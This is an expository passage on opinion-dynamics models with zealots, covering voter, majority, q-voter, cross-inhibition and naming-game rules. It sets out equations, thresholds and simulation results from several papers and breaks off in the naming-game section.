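When a camp backs the weaker option, whether it converts hubs or ordinary members can decide if the better option survives. When the options are equally good, converting hubs gains the camp speed or a larger average share. Njougouo, Reina and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of zealots in a population of susceptible agents*, simulated 1,000 agents choosing between A and an option B that was 10% weaker. Eliminating A took more than 100 zealots for B when they were the agents with the fewest links, but 16 were enough when they were the biggest hubs.

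That result holds for agents who copy a single neighbour, or nearly do. The same zealots had very different effects on agents who followed the majority of their neighbours and on agents who hardly listened to anyone.

### One function for several copying rules

The model covers all these cases with a single parameter. Suppose an agent has n_A neighbours holding A and n_B holding B. Weighted by quality, A's share of the neighbourhood is

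x = n_A / (n_A + Q·n_B).

After updating, the agent holds A with probability

P(x) = ½ − ½·(1 − 2x)^α if x is at most ½,

P(x) = ½ + ½·(2x − 1)^α if x is above ½,

and otherwise holds B. The agent's own previous opinion plays no part.

The parameter α is the pooling error. *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a measure of how crudely agents sum up the opinions around them, for example because they hear only some of their neighbours or record some opinions wrongly. At α = 0, the agent makes no error and adopts the option with the larger weighted share, which is majority rule. At α = 1, the function reduces to P(x) = x, the weighted voter model. As α grows beyond 1, the choice gets closer to a coin flip.

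With Q = 0.9 and ten neighbours, the probability of holding A after an update is:

| Neighbours holding A | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 100% | 89.8% | 81.6% | 75.2% |

Agents overweight the majority opinion among their neighbours when α < 1 and the minority opinion when α > 1. For any α, an agent whose neighbours all agree adopts their opinion, so unanimity remains an absorbing state.

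The effect of quality also depends on the rule. Under the voter rule, a 10% advantage makes every agent with mixed neighbours slightly more likely to choose A, but under majority rule it affects an agent with fewer than 19 neighbours only when those neighbours are evenly split.

### Sixteen hubs or more than a hundred ordinary agents

Njougouo and colleagues grew the simulated network one agent at a time. Each newcomer linked to eight existing agents, preferring those that already had many links, so the minimum degree is 8 and the degree distribution follows a power law with exponent 3. Half the agents, chosen at random, started with one option and the rest with the other, and Q was 0.9. They averaged the results over 30 runs, each lasting 400,000 steps, or about 400 updates per agent.

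The first set of simulations used up to 160 zealots (150 in the preprint), all with degree 8. With 128 or more zealots, the group reached consensus on B for α from roughly 0.5 up to 1. At α = 0, every susceptible agent ended up with A even with 128 zealots. At α = 1.5, the two options coexisted.

The second set used at most 16 zealots, drawn from one of four degree ranges: exactly 8, 15 to 25, 35 to 45, or at least 60. Within each of the three upper ranges, the best-connected agents became zealots first. At α = 0.5 and α = 1, B's final share rose with both the number of zealots and their degree, although Njougouo and colleagues note in the preprint that the effect of degree did not hold for a single zealot. Making the 16 best-connected agents zealots produced consensus on B. At α = 1.5, neither number nor degree made much difference, and the group always split into two nearly equal camps.

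The comparison between 16 and more than 100 zealots is less surprising when we count link ends. The network has nearly 16,000 of them. The 128 zealots of degree 8 hold 1,024, or 6.5%. In a network grown this way, the 16 biggest hubs should hold roughly 1,600, or 10%. So the hubs were more effective because they had many more links each, not because they had more effect per link.

### The mean-field equation

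To go beyond one type of network, Njougouo and colleagues used the heterogeneous mean-field approximation, which treats all agents of the same degree alike. Three quantities are needed for each degree k or for the network as a whole:

- e_k is the share of all link ends that belong to agents of degree k.
- ζ_k is the share of those agents who are zealots for B.
- ω is the share of all link ends that belong to agents holding A, as in the section on hubs.

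In this notation, which is slightly simpler than the original, the equation is

dω/dt = −ω + Σ_k e_k·(1 − ζ_k) · Σ_ℓ C(k, ℓ)·ω^(k−ℓ)·(1 − ω)^ℓ · P((k − ℓ)/(k − ℓ + Q·ℓ)).

The first term, −ω, subtracts all of A's current support, because everyone updates once per unit of time on average. The rest of the equation adds the support A gains from those updates.

The outer sum runs over the degrees. The factor e_k weights the agents of each degree by their link ends, because a hub that adopts A adds more to ω than an ordinary agent does. The factor 1 − ζ_k removes the zealots, who never adopt A.

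The inner sum runs over ℓ, the number of an agent's k neighbours who hold B, while the other k − ℓ hold A. Each neighbour holds A with probability ω, the probability that a random link leads to a supporter of A. If the neighbours' opinions are independent, the probability that exactly ℓ of them hold B is C(k, ℓ)·ω^(k−ℓ)·(1 − ω)^ℓ. The last factor in each term of the sum is the probability that an agent with those neighbours chooses A.

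When ω is one half, the neighbours of an agent of degree 8 split four to four with probability 70/256, or 27%. The weighted share x is then 4/7.6, so at α = 1 the agent adopts A with probability 52.6%. The equation multiplies these two probabilities and sums the products over all nine possible splits.

If nobody holds A, A can't gain anyone, so ω = 0 is always an equilibrium. Full support for A is never an equilibrium, because at ω = 1 the rate of change equals minus the zealots' edge share.

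### When A dies out

Whether A can disappear depends on whether it would recover from a very small share. When A is rare, an updating agent of degree k has exactly one neighbour holding A with probability of about k·ω, and almost never has two. A therefore recovers only if

Σ_k e_k·(1 − ζ_k)·k·P(1/(1 + (k − 1)·Q)) > 1.

Reina and colleagues derived this condition for networks without zealots, and the factor 1 − ζ_k extends it to networks with zealots. The left side measures how much new support for A each unit of existing support produces before its holder updates.

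At α = 1, P(x) is just x, and each term contains the factor k/(1 + (k − 1)·Q). For large k this is close to 1/Q. What remains of the sum is the edge share of the susceptible agents, 1 − E, where E is the edge share of the zealots. A then dies out if (1 − E)/Q is at most 1, which means

E ≥ 1 − Q.

This threshold is the same as for a fully linked group, except that it counts link ends instead of agents. With Q = 0.9, the zealots need about 10% of the link ends to reach it. Below the threshold, A's share of the link ends settles at about 1 − E/(1 − Q).

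The threshold for extinction is slightly lower when agents have few neighbours. If everyone has k neighbours, the condition becomes E ≥ (1 − Q)·(1 − 1/k), so for k = 8 the threshold is 8.75% instead of 10%. In the extreme case, an agent with one neighbour copies that neighbour whatever the quality of its option, so A's advantage has no effect.

The case with exponent 2.5, a minimum degree of 8 and zealots on every node of degree 60 or more shows how much zealots' position matters. Njougouo and colleagues do not report the zealots' share of the link ends, but it can be calculated from the degree distribution. These zealots make up 4.5% of the agents and hold 35.5% of the link ends. The average degree is 22.5, so the same number of zealots on nodes of degree 8 would hold 4.5% × 8/22.5, or 1.6%, of the link ends.

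So the hub zealots hold more than three times the threshold of 10%, and the low-degree zealots about a sixth of it. Repeating the calculation for other exponents, again with Q = 0.9 and α = 1, gives:

| Exponent γ | Zealots, share of agents | Edge share as hubs | A's edge share | Edge share at degree 8 | A's edge share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.5% | 35.5% | 0 | 1.6% | 83% |
| 3.0 | 1.6% | 12.6% | 0 | 0.8% | 91% |
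| 3.5 | 0.6% | 4.5% | 51% | 0.4% | 96% |

The number of zealots falls from row to row, because the strategy converts every node above degree 60 and such nodes become rarer as γ rises. The table therefore allows a fair comparison of positions only within a row. Hub zealots are weaker in more equal networks partly because there are fewer of them.

Even at γ = 3.5, the few hub zealots cut A's share of link ends to about half. Njougouo and colleagues describe a return to a large fraction supporting A at this γ, but with these degrees A would have only a narrow lead at α = 1.

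The same formula explains the ordering in the simulations with 16 zealots, who reach the threshold only when they occupy the biggest hubs. At degree 8 they hold 0.8% of the link ends, which should leave A with about 91%. At degrees 15 to 25 they hold about 2.5%, which leaves A with about 73%, and at degrees 35 to 45 they hold about 4%, which leaves A with a little over half.

### The critical exponent and the critical quality ratio

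Njougouo and colleagues solved the full equation numerically for values of α between 0 and 2. With hub zealots, exponent 2.5 and Q = 0.9, consensus on B was the only stable outcome for every α between 0.41 and 1.10, so A disappeared even if almost everyone started with it. With the same number of zealots on nodes of degree 8, A kept a large majority near α = 1.

When the exponent γ was varied, hub zealots could eliminate A only if γ was below about 3.31. With γ fixed at 3, the corresponding boundary for the quality ratio was about 0.83.

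In both the preprint and the journal version, the text and a figure caption contradict each other about which side of Q = 0.83 favours B. According to the text, B can win when Q is above that value. According to the caption, consensus on B is the only stable outcome below it. The condition E ≥ 1 − Q shows that the text is right, because it means A dies out when Q is at least 1 − E, which is 0.87 for γ = 3 and an edge share of 12.6%. A lower Q means a larger difference in quality, and zealots can overcome only a small difference.

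At α = 1, the edge-share condition puts the critical exponent near 3.1 and the critical quality ratio near 0.87. The published values of 3.31 and 0.83 are more favourable to B because they cover any value of α, and zealots do best slightly below 1. When A is rare, P(x) is close to α·x. The condition for A to be unable to recover then becomes

E ≥ 1 − Q/α.

At α = 0.95 and Q = 0.9, the requirement is about 5%, roughly half that under the pure voter rule. A slight tendency to follow the majority makes agents neglect a small minority for A, but does little to protect a large majority for A. When α is much lower, that protection is strong enough to keep a group that starts mostly on A there.

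None of these critical values applies to all social networks. In *Heterogeneous Mean-Field Analysis of Best-of-n Decision Making in Networks with Zealots*, an earlier conference paper on the same model, Njougouo, Carletti and colleagues (2024) used a minimum degree of 1 and defined hubs as nodes with at least 100 neighbours. With these settings, the critical exponent was only about 2.33. At γ = 2.5, hub zealots left the group evenly divided near α = 1 instead of eliminating A.

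Much of this comes from the stricter definition of a hub. At exponent 3, nodes of degree 100 or more in such a network hold only about 0.6% of the link ends, while nodes of degree 60 or more hold 12.6% when the minimum degree is 8. Only the edge share needed carries over from one network to another, and even that changes when many agents have only one or two neighbours.

The upper limit of the range for α is also uncertain. By the condition above, hub zealots with 35.5% of the link ends should eliminate A up to an α of about 1.4, not 1.10. The difference probably arises because the numerical sums stop at some largest degree, which the paper does not specify. In a group of 1,000, nobody can have more than 999 neighbours, and stopping there lowers the hubs' share of link ends from 35.5% to about 29%. A lower cut-off would reduce it further. The hubs' share is still well above the threshold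 at α = 1, so the conclusion for that case doesn't depend on the cut-off, but the exact limits of the range do.

### Majority rule and deadlock

Without zealots, a fully linked group behaves in one of three ways, as Reina and colleagues show:

| Pooling error | Outcome without zealots | Range for Q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| α below Q | consensus on A or B, depending on the start | below 0.9 |
| α between Q and 1/Q | consensus on A from any mixed start | 0.9 to 1.11 |
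| α above 1/Q | lasting coexistence | above 1.11 |

In simulations of 500 agents, Reina and colleagues found that agents that put more effort into summing up their neighbours' opinions reached consensus faster, but sometimes on the wrong option. The voter model lies in the middle range of effort, where the group finds the better option most reliably.

In the middle range, the outcome doesn't depend on the starting opinions. This strength becomes a weakness when there are zealots, because a large initial majority for A gives no lasting protection. Zealots exert the same pressure for as long as the process runs, and if they hold enough link ends, the group ends up with B from any starting point.

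Under majority rule, the outcome depends heavily on the initial split. In a fully linked group with Q = 0.9, an agent adopts A whenever A's unweighted share is above Q/(1 + Q), or 47.4%. A group that starts evenly split is above that threshold, so all susceptible agents move to A and stay there. The same group would settle on B, even without zealots, if A started at 45%.

On the simulated network, ties also favour A. An agent with eight neighbours needs only four of them to hold A, and at an even split it has at least four with probability 64%. This helps explain why 128 low-degree zealots had no effect on anyone else at α = 0. Njougouo and colleagues conclude that zealots have only a marginal impact under majority rule. That is accurate for groups that start evenly split, but it would not hold if B already had a clear lead.

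Hub zealots reduce A's share under majority rule in very unequal networks. At γ = 2.5 and α close to 0, A's stable share was between one half and one. But that share counts link ends, many of which belong to the zealots, so it understates A's majority among the ordinary agents.

Whether a small minority can survive under majority rule also depends on how many neighbours agents have. In the conference paper, where the minimum degree was 1, any small group of A supporters could take over nearly the whole network when α was near 0 and γ was 3.5. Most agents in that network have only one neighbour, whom they copy. Agents with two neighbours adopt A if at least one neighbour holds it, because A wins ties. Together, these two groups have enough link ends for A's support to grow from almost nothing. At γ = 3 they have slightly too few, and A needed a starting share of around 30%.

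Above α = 1/Q, the group is deadlocked because agents give too much weight to minorities. If B is rare, an agent with a small share b of B neighbours adopts B with a probability of about α·Q·b. This is more than b, so B spreads. A likewise spreads when it is rare, so neither option can eliminate the other. The larger α is, the closer the split gets to 50–50.

Deadlock protects A from zealots, but it also removes almost all the benefit of A's better quality. At α = 1.5 and Q = 0.9, A has only about half of the group even when there are no zealots. Adding sixteen zealots makes little difference there because agents respond so little to others.

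### How much extra quality makes up for zealots

A large enough increase in an option's quality should be able to offset the effect of zealots. Njougouo and colleagues worked through an example with a fully connected group and α = 1.16, starting with a quality of 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Because this α is above 1/Q, the group doesn't reach consensus even without zealots, and A settles at 60%.

When zealots for B make up 20% of the group, A's share falls from 60% to 10%. Only the other 80%, the susceptible agents, can hold A, so restoring its share to 60% requires each of them to hold A with probability 0.60/0.80, or 75%. Solving P(x) = 0.75 gives a weighted share x of about 0.78, which by the definition of x means a quality ratio of about 0.43. B's quality is still 0.9, so A's has to rise from 1 to about 2.08.

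Repeating the calculation for other zealot shares shows how quickly the requirement grows:

| Zealots for B | Quality A needs to return to 60% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 4.2 |
| 35% | 8.6 |
| 40% | out of reach |

The requirement becomes infinite when the zealots' share reaches one minus the share to be restored. Beyond that point, too few susceptible agents remain to restore that share, even if all of them hold A.

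Njougouo and colleagues chose an α above 1 because of this limit. Under the voter rule, the group starts from complete consensus on A, and raising A's quality can't restore that consensus once zealots for B are present. A lower target is reachable under the voter rule too. To hold A at 60% against 20% zealots, Q has to fall to 0.5 by the formula for fully linked groups, which means raising A's quality to 1.8. In both cases A has to become about twice as persuasive to keep a 60% majority.

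Quality here means transmission strength, so an organisation could achieve the increase by communicating more often. The calculation assumes that the zealots do not respond by communicating more often too.

### Why ordinary zealots won with too few links

The edge-share condition, adjusted for the degrees in the simulated network, requires the zealots to hold about 9.4% of the link ends at α = 1, which takes about 187 zealots of degree 8. But 128 such zealots, holding 6.5% of the link ends, were enough in the simulations.

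Chance is a likely explanation. The equation predicts that A keeps about 31% of the link ends against 128 zealots, but it describes an infinitely large group. In a finite group, fluctuations can eliminate A for good. Because of its hubs, this network fluctuates as much as a fully linked group of about 500, which gives A's share a standard deviation of roughly ten percentage points. A standard estimate for such processes gives an average time to extinction of several hundred units, about as long as the simulations lasted. With 160 zealots, the predicted share is only about 14%, and A disappears sooner.

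*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2013) calculates how this wait depends on the size of a fully linked group. Its model comes from evolutionary game theory, but one case is equivalent to the weighted voter model and has the same threshold. Above the threshold, the number of steps until the zealots' option wins grows only as N·ln N, where N is the number of susceptible agents. The number of steps grows as N^1.5 at the threshold and exponentially with N below it.

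Finite groups can therefore make the threshold much less sharp. Even in a group of 100, the waits can become impractically long when zealots are few. In *Breaking coexistence*, Kitching and colleagues could simulate one type of evolutionary game only for zealot shares above a certain level, because the process took too long below it.

Simulating a larger network would test this explanation. If chance extinction is responsible, 1,280 zealots of degree 8 in a network of 10,000 agents should fail to eliminate A at α = 1 within any practical time, even though they hold the same share of the link ends as 128 zealots among 1,000 agents. All the agent-based simulations in the zealot study used 1,000 agents, so they can't show whether there is a true threshold or whether A dies out only in small groups.

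For lower values of α, the starting point matters more than chance. Njougouo and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of 160 low-degree zealots. The two agreed well overall, but at a few values of α the simulated groups lost A even though a large majority for A was possible under the equation. They explain that these runs started with 60% of the agents holding A, which was below the tipping point predicted by the equation, and that a larger initial majority would have survived. The equation also agreed well with the corresponding simulations of 22 hub zealots.

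### Where the approximation may fail

The mean-field equation treats an agent's neighbours as independent, and Reina and colleagues found that local structure can make it unreliable. They arranged 500 agents in rings where each was linked only to its nearest neighbours. With few links per agent and no zealots, the simulated groups chose A across a much wider range of α and Q than the equation predicted. Rewiring the links at random, without changing how many each agent had, brought the simulations closer to the equation's predictions.

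Local structure helped the better option in that test, but the test had neither zealots nor hubs, so closely knit groups may not resist hub zealots in the same way.

The equation gives all agents of the same degree the same average neighbourhood, so it also misses the small branches, studied by Tunstall, that zealots cut off from the rest of the network. Such branches can occur when the minimum degree is 1, as in the conference paper, but are very unlikely when it is 8.

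The pooling-error function is also an approximation. Intermediate values of α are meant to represent agents who consult only some of their neighbours, but sampling neighbours directly gives different probabilities. If A's weighted share is 52.6%, an agent who samples three opinions with these weights and follows the majority adopts A with probability 53.9%, while the function with α = 0.5 gives 61.5%. When α is below 1, the function is very steep near an even split, so it strongly amplifies small leads. The endpoints, α = 0 and α = 1, correspond exactly to rules that agents could follow, and the results there are easier to interpret than a limit such as 0.41.

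*A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (2025) gives some independent mathematical support for the idea that a single summary of the network can determine a threshold. Its theorem covers networks with one-way links, in which agents misperceive the opinions around them with a bias towards one side. Below a critical bias, the disfavoured opinion survives for a long time. Above it, the group quickly reaches consensus on the favoured opinion, even if everybody starts with the other. The critical bias depends on how the number of agents someone listens to relates to the number who listen to them, not on the full list of degrees. The theorem concerns biased agents, not zealots, so it doesn't confirm the edge-share condition itself.

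On networks with one-way links, an agent's number of followers can be a poor guide to its influence, so that condition would need a different measure.

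## Agents that weigh several opinions before switching

In the simulations of the previous section, 128 zealots with few links took over groups that copied a single neighbour, but had no effect on agents who followed the majority of their neighbours (α = 0). Much of the zealots' influence therefore comes from the copying rule. A voter-model agent can switch after hearing from one neighbour who disagrees. If agents switch only after hearing from two or three such neighbours, a small minority converts almost nobody, but a group that has settled on the worse option is also much harder to shift to the better one.

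### Three responses to a minority

Suppose a share x of the group holds an opinion. Let f(x) be the rate at which an agent who disagrees switches to it. In the voter model, f(x) = x, so doubling the share of supporters doubles the rate. Kitching and colleagues study the more general form f(x) = x^q, where the exponent q is unrelated to the quality ratio Q. When 10% of the group holds the opinion, each agent who disagrees switches at a rate of 0.10 if q = 1, 0.01 if q = 2, and 0.32 if q = 0.5.

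The exponent changes what zealots can achieve. Take two equally good options, with 10% of the group as zealots for B and everyone linked to everyone. The rate equations give the following long-run shares for A:

| Exponent q | All other agents start with A | The group starts evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 (voter model) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 0% |

Of the three copying rules, only the linear one (q = 1) lets 10% of zealots win regardless of how opinion is initially split. When q is 2, A's initial majority protects it. A eventually becomes the minority when q is 0.5, but it survives because small minorities have disproportionate influence.

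Kitching and colleagues derive a general condition for when a group that is almost unanimous for B will stay that way:

(1 − ζ)·f′(0) < 1,

where f′(0) is the slope of f for a tiny minority. The left side is the number of new supporters that each remaining A supporter wins before giving up A itself. In the voter model the slope is 1, so any positive share of zealots satisfies the condition. For q above 1 the slope is zero, and the last A supporters always disappear. For q below 1 it is infinite, and no number of zealots can eliminate A from a very large group. With q = 0.5, A keeps about 15% even if half the group are zealots for B.

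Experiments with people give different values for the exponent. Kitching and colleagues cite 0.24 and 0.46 from the psychologist Bibb Latané's work on social impact, and 1.31 from a study of how languages compete. Starnini and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the choice of participants. Experiments that find exponents below 1 typically use people without strong prior opinions, while those that find exponents above 1 test people who already hold an opinion and then hear others contradict it. The second kind is closer to a group with an established consensus. One reanalysis found that people gave extra weight to majorities, but the effect was hard to distinguish from linear copying. In a field experiment on Twitter, a threshold explained the spread of hashtags better than independent exposures did.

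### Switching only when q others agree

For whole numbers, x^q is the probability that q randomly chosen agents all hold the opinion. Mobilia (2015), in *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots*, added zealots to this rule:

1. Pick a random agent. If it is a zealot, nothing happens.
2. Otherwise, the agent consults q others. It switches if all of them hold the opposite opinion, and keeps its own opinion if they don't.

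With q = 2, this is the same as following the majority of three opinions, counting one's own. If all zealots back B, A's share changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − ζ − a)·a^q − a·(1 − a)^q.

The first term counts susceptible holders of B who find q supporters of A, and the second counts holders of A who find q supporters of B. Setting the rate to zero for q = 2 gives a = 0 and

a = [(3 − ζ) ± √((3 − ζ)² − 8)] / 4.

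The larger value is a stable share for A. The smaller one is a tipping point, below which A dies out.

| Zealots for B | A's stable share | Converts to B | A survives if it starts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 1.5% | 56.5% |
| 15% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| 17% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 68.4% |
| 18% | none | everyone | no starting share |

The first 50 zealots in a group of 1,000 make only about three converts, because an agent must meet two supporters of B at once to convert. Each convert makes the next such meeting more likely, which explains the abrupt switch near 17% described earlier. When zealots make up exactly 3 − 2√2 of the group, or about 17.2%, the stable share of B supporters and the tipping point merge and disappear. This critical share of zealots rises with q, the number of supporters an agent must meet at once, to 25% for q = 3, 29.5% for q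 = 4 and 32.6% for q = 5.

As in the weighted voter model, a finite group eventually switches to B by chance, even below the critical share. Mobilia found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size below the critical share, but only logarithmically above it.

When both options have equally many zealots, the voter model fluctuates around an even split. The q-voter model instead has two stable states, one with a majority for each option, as long as each side's zealots make up less than (q − 1)/(2q) of the population. For q = 2, this threshold is 25%. If zealots make up 20% on each side, the majority opinion holds 72% of the population, including its zealots, and the other holds 28%. Random fluctuations occasionally switch which opinion has the majority. In Mobilia's sample runs with these settings, the first complete reversal took about 625 units of time with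 100 agents and about 200,000 with 300.

A small difference between the camps also matters far more than under linear copying. In one of Mobilia's examples, 1,000 agents use q = 3, with 280 zealots on one side and 220 on the other. In the voter model, an average of 56% of agents would hold the larger camp's opinion. In the q-voter simulation, every susceptible agent started with the smaller camp's opinion, and most held it for about 60,000 units of time before the group switched to the larger camp's. Mobilia estimates that switching back would take about 10^85 units.

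Real groups mix cautious and impressionable people. Mellor, Mobilia and Zia (2016), in *A Heterogeneous Out-of-Equilibrium Nonlinear q-Voter Model with Zealotry*, let some susceptible agents consult q₁ others and the rest q₂, and still found distinct regimes of low and high zealotry. When both opinions have the same number of zealots, an even split becomes stable once the share of susceptible agents times their average q falls below 1. The threshold is therefore the same whether half the susceptible agents consult one other agent and half consult three, or all of them consult two.

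Agents can also weigh several voices one at a time. In the model of Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, each agent remembers the last M opinions it heard and expresses the most frequent one. If the two are tied, it expresses either with equal probability. Their approach is to find the probability Φ(r) that such an agent expresses an opinion that makes up a share r of everything it hears. With a committed share C, a steady state requires

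r = C + (1 − C)·Φ(r).

When agents remember only one opinion (M = 1), Φ(r) = r, which is the voter model, and any committed minority gradually wins. The same is true for M = 2, because ties cancel the effect of the second opinion. A threshold first appears at M = 3, because two older opinions can then outnumber the latest one. In that case Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³, and the committed share must exceed one-ninth, or about 11%, to win. For M = 5 it must exceed about 16.5%.

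All these figures assume that any agent can meet any other. On structured networks, the critical share also depends on which agents are committed. *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025) compares ways of choosing them by the critical share each requires. It uses a version of the naming game (a model of how conventions form, covered in the next section) in which people interact in groups.

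### Becoming undecided first

Consulting several agents at once takes memory and time, which simple robots and insects may lack. Cross-inhibition achieves a similar effect with one message at a time. It comes from honeybees, whose scouts give "stop signals" to scouts that advertise a rival nest site. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, compared it with the voter model under the following rules:

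1. An agent hears one randomly chosen other agent. Supporters of the better option speak more often.
2. If the listener holds the opposite opinion, it drops its own and becomes undecided.
3. If the listener is already undecided, it adopts the opinion it hears.
4. Undecided agents say nothing, and zealots never update.

A supporter of A joins B only after hearing B twice with no message for A in between. If it hears A after the first message for B, it returns to A.

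Let a and b be the shares of all agents who hold A and B, including zealots, and let u = 1 − a − b be the undecided share. The rate equations are

da/dt = u·a − Q·b·(a − ζ_A),

db/dt = Q·u·b − a·(b − ζ_B).

In each line, the first term is recruitment from the undecided, and the second is the loss of susceptible supporters who hear the other side. The factor Q appears in every term where agents hear B, because B's supporters speak less often.

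Suppose the options are equally good (Q = 1) and each has zealots making up 10% of the group. The voter model settles at 50–50. Under cross-inhibition, the group settles with 78.5% on one option, 11.5% on the other (10% zealots and 1.5% ordinary supporters) and 10% undecided. Two such stable states exist, one for each option, until zealots make up 20% of the group on each side (40% in total). Beyond that, cross-inhibition also ends in deadlock.

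The difference is just as large when all the zealots back a weaker option. With Q = 0.9, the same equations and the earlier voter formula give:

| Zealots for B | A's share, weighted voter model | A's share, cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 78% |
| 15% | 0% | 61% |
| 16% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-inhibition figures apply to groups that start mostly on A. With 10% zealots for B and nobody undecided at the start, B takes over completely if less than roughly 54% of the group starts on A. The voter model with fewer than 10% zealots has no such threshold.

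Reina and colleagues ran both rules on a swarm of 100 Kilobots with equally good options. Each robot used the latest message from its neighbours to update its opinion every 30 seconds. Each experiment lasted an hour and began with opinions evenly split and an equal number of zealots for each option.

| Rule | Zealots | Other robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 4 | 96 | Undecided most of the time, with unstable agreement |
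| Voter | 20 | 80 | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | 80 | Rapid agreement that lasted the whole hour |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | 70 | Large majorities that changed sides more than once |

Two zealots for each option were thus enough to destabilise a swarm of 96 voter-model robots. Each row is a single run, so the table doesn't show how likely any outcome is, but the results fit the exact formula for zealots on both sides. It predicts that one option or the other will have more than 90% of the 96 ordinary robots only about 6% of the time. The results fit even though the formula assumes that every robot can hear every other, and these robots could hear only neighbours within about 10 centimetres.

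Computer scientists study the same rule as "undecided state dynamics", a fast way for a network to agree on its initial majority opinion. In *Undecided State Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, Berenbrink, Biermeier and Hahn (2024) make all supporters of one opinion slightly stubborn, instead of making a few completely stubborn. Each keeps its opinion with probability p when it meets an opponent. If the stubborn side starts with x₁ supporters and the other with x₂, the stubborn side almost certainly wins when p is clearly above 1 − x₁/x₂ and almost certainly loses when p is clearly below it. A side that starts with 40% against 60% therefore needs p to be above one-third. Under cross-inhibition, a large minority can overturn a majority without any zealots if all its members are moderately reluctant to switch.

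### What the resistance costs

Cross-inhibition protects whatever the group currently believes. Suppose A is better (Q = 0.9) and both options have equally many zealots. The equations above give these shares for A:

| Zealots on each side | Weighted voter model, any start | Cross-inhibition, starting on A | Cross-inhibition, starting on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 96% | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 12% |
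| 15% | 56% | 69% | 69% |

With 2% zealots on each side, the voter group reaches 84% for A even if it starts on B. The cross-inhibition group reaches a larger majority if it starts on A, but if it starts on B, almost nobody except the zealots ever supports A. Reina and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations that began with agreement on the worse option. The weighted voter model soon recovered, while cross-inhibition rarely did within a reasonable time unless the options differed greatly or there were many zealots.

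The last row shows why more zealots can help A. At just under 15% on each side, the zealots for A keep enough ordinary agents doubtful that the consensus on B is no longer stable. The group then moves to A from any starting point, although with a smaller majority. This depends on A having zealots of its own, since extra zealots who all back B only make it harder for the group to reach A.

The same drawback appears when agents consult two others at once. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* gives the better option an advantage by letting its supporters reconsider less often. Under the voter rule, this advantage is enough for the better option to win in any large group without zealots. If agents switch only when both of the agents they consult disagree with them, the better option wins only from a starting share above r/(1 + r), where r is how often its supporters reconsider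 relative to the other side. If they reconsider half as often, for example, the better option must start with more than a third of the group.

A steady supply of outside evidence doesn't necessarily help either. In *Biased Opinion Dynamics*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and Cruciani (2020) start with everyone on an inferior status quo. At each update, an agent adopts the superior option with a fixed probability, and otherwise follows either the voter rule or the majority of its neighbours, depending on the model. They found that the network's structure made little difference to the speed of change under the voter rule, but that dense networks slowed it under majority rule. The fully linked case is easy to work out. If the fixed probability is 10%, support for the status quo halves about every seven units of time under the voter rule. Under majority rule, the superior option stalls at about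 10% support, because agents who follow their neighbours still see a large majority for the status quo.

The harm a mistake does depends on how different the options are. Reina and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for many decisions, since a bee colony gets the benefit of whichever site it chooses. If the sites are nearly equal, settling on the slightly worse one may do less harm than failing to settle at all. Cross-inhibition suits such decisions because it is most likely to keep the worse option when the difference is small. The argument is weaker for human opinions, where quality means how easily an idea spreads, because an idea that spreads almost as well as its rival can be much more harmful.

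Zakir and colleagues compared direct copying with cross-inhibition when outside influence favoured an option about 8% worse than the other. When 5% of updates came from outside the group and about three-quarters of those favoured the worse option, robots that copied directly split evenly. Cross-inhibition always produced a clear majority, but sometimes for the worse option. Larger swarms using cross-inhibition chose the worse option less often when they started evenly split, because chance was less likely to tip the group towards it.

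Zakir and colleagues compare the deadlock to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unresponsive. They compare the wrong majority to astroturfing, which makes an opinion look more popular than it is. They suggest direct copying for swarms that report to a human operator, who can treat a narrow majority as a sign that the choice is hard. Cross-inhibition suits swarms that must act on their own, such as robots choosing which fire to fight first.

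## Overturning an established convention in groups of people and language models

Conventions, such as the word a group uses for something, resist change much as a consensus does under cross-inhibition, because a new word is of little use until others use it too. The smallest committed share of a group that can overturn an established convention is called the critical mass. Researchers have measured it in models, in groups of people and in groups of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

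### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group comes to share a word. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two words, A and B:

1. A random agent, the speaker, says a word from its list. If the list contains both words, it picks one at random.
2. If the listener, a random neighbour, already has that word, both agents delete the other one. If not, the listener adds the word and keeps its old one.

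In the voter model, an agent holding A can switch to B after hearing it once, but here the agent only adds B to its list. It drops A after a later match on B, but a match on A before then removes B from the list.

Suppose everyone uses A except for a share ζ of zealots for B. Let a and b be the shares of susceptible agents with only A or only B on their lists, and m the share with both. In a large, fully linked group,

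da/dt = −a·b + m² + m·a − ζ·a,

db/dt = −a·b + m² + m·b + (3/2)·ζ·m.

The last term of the first equation is the rate at which zealots add B to the lists of agents who had only A. In the second, agents with both words settle on B by hearing it from a zealot (ζ·m) or by saying it to one (half as often). Starting from agreement on A, the equations lead to these long-run shares:

| Zealots for B | Only A | Both words | Converted to B |
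|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 74% | 12% | 5% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

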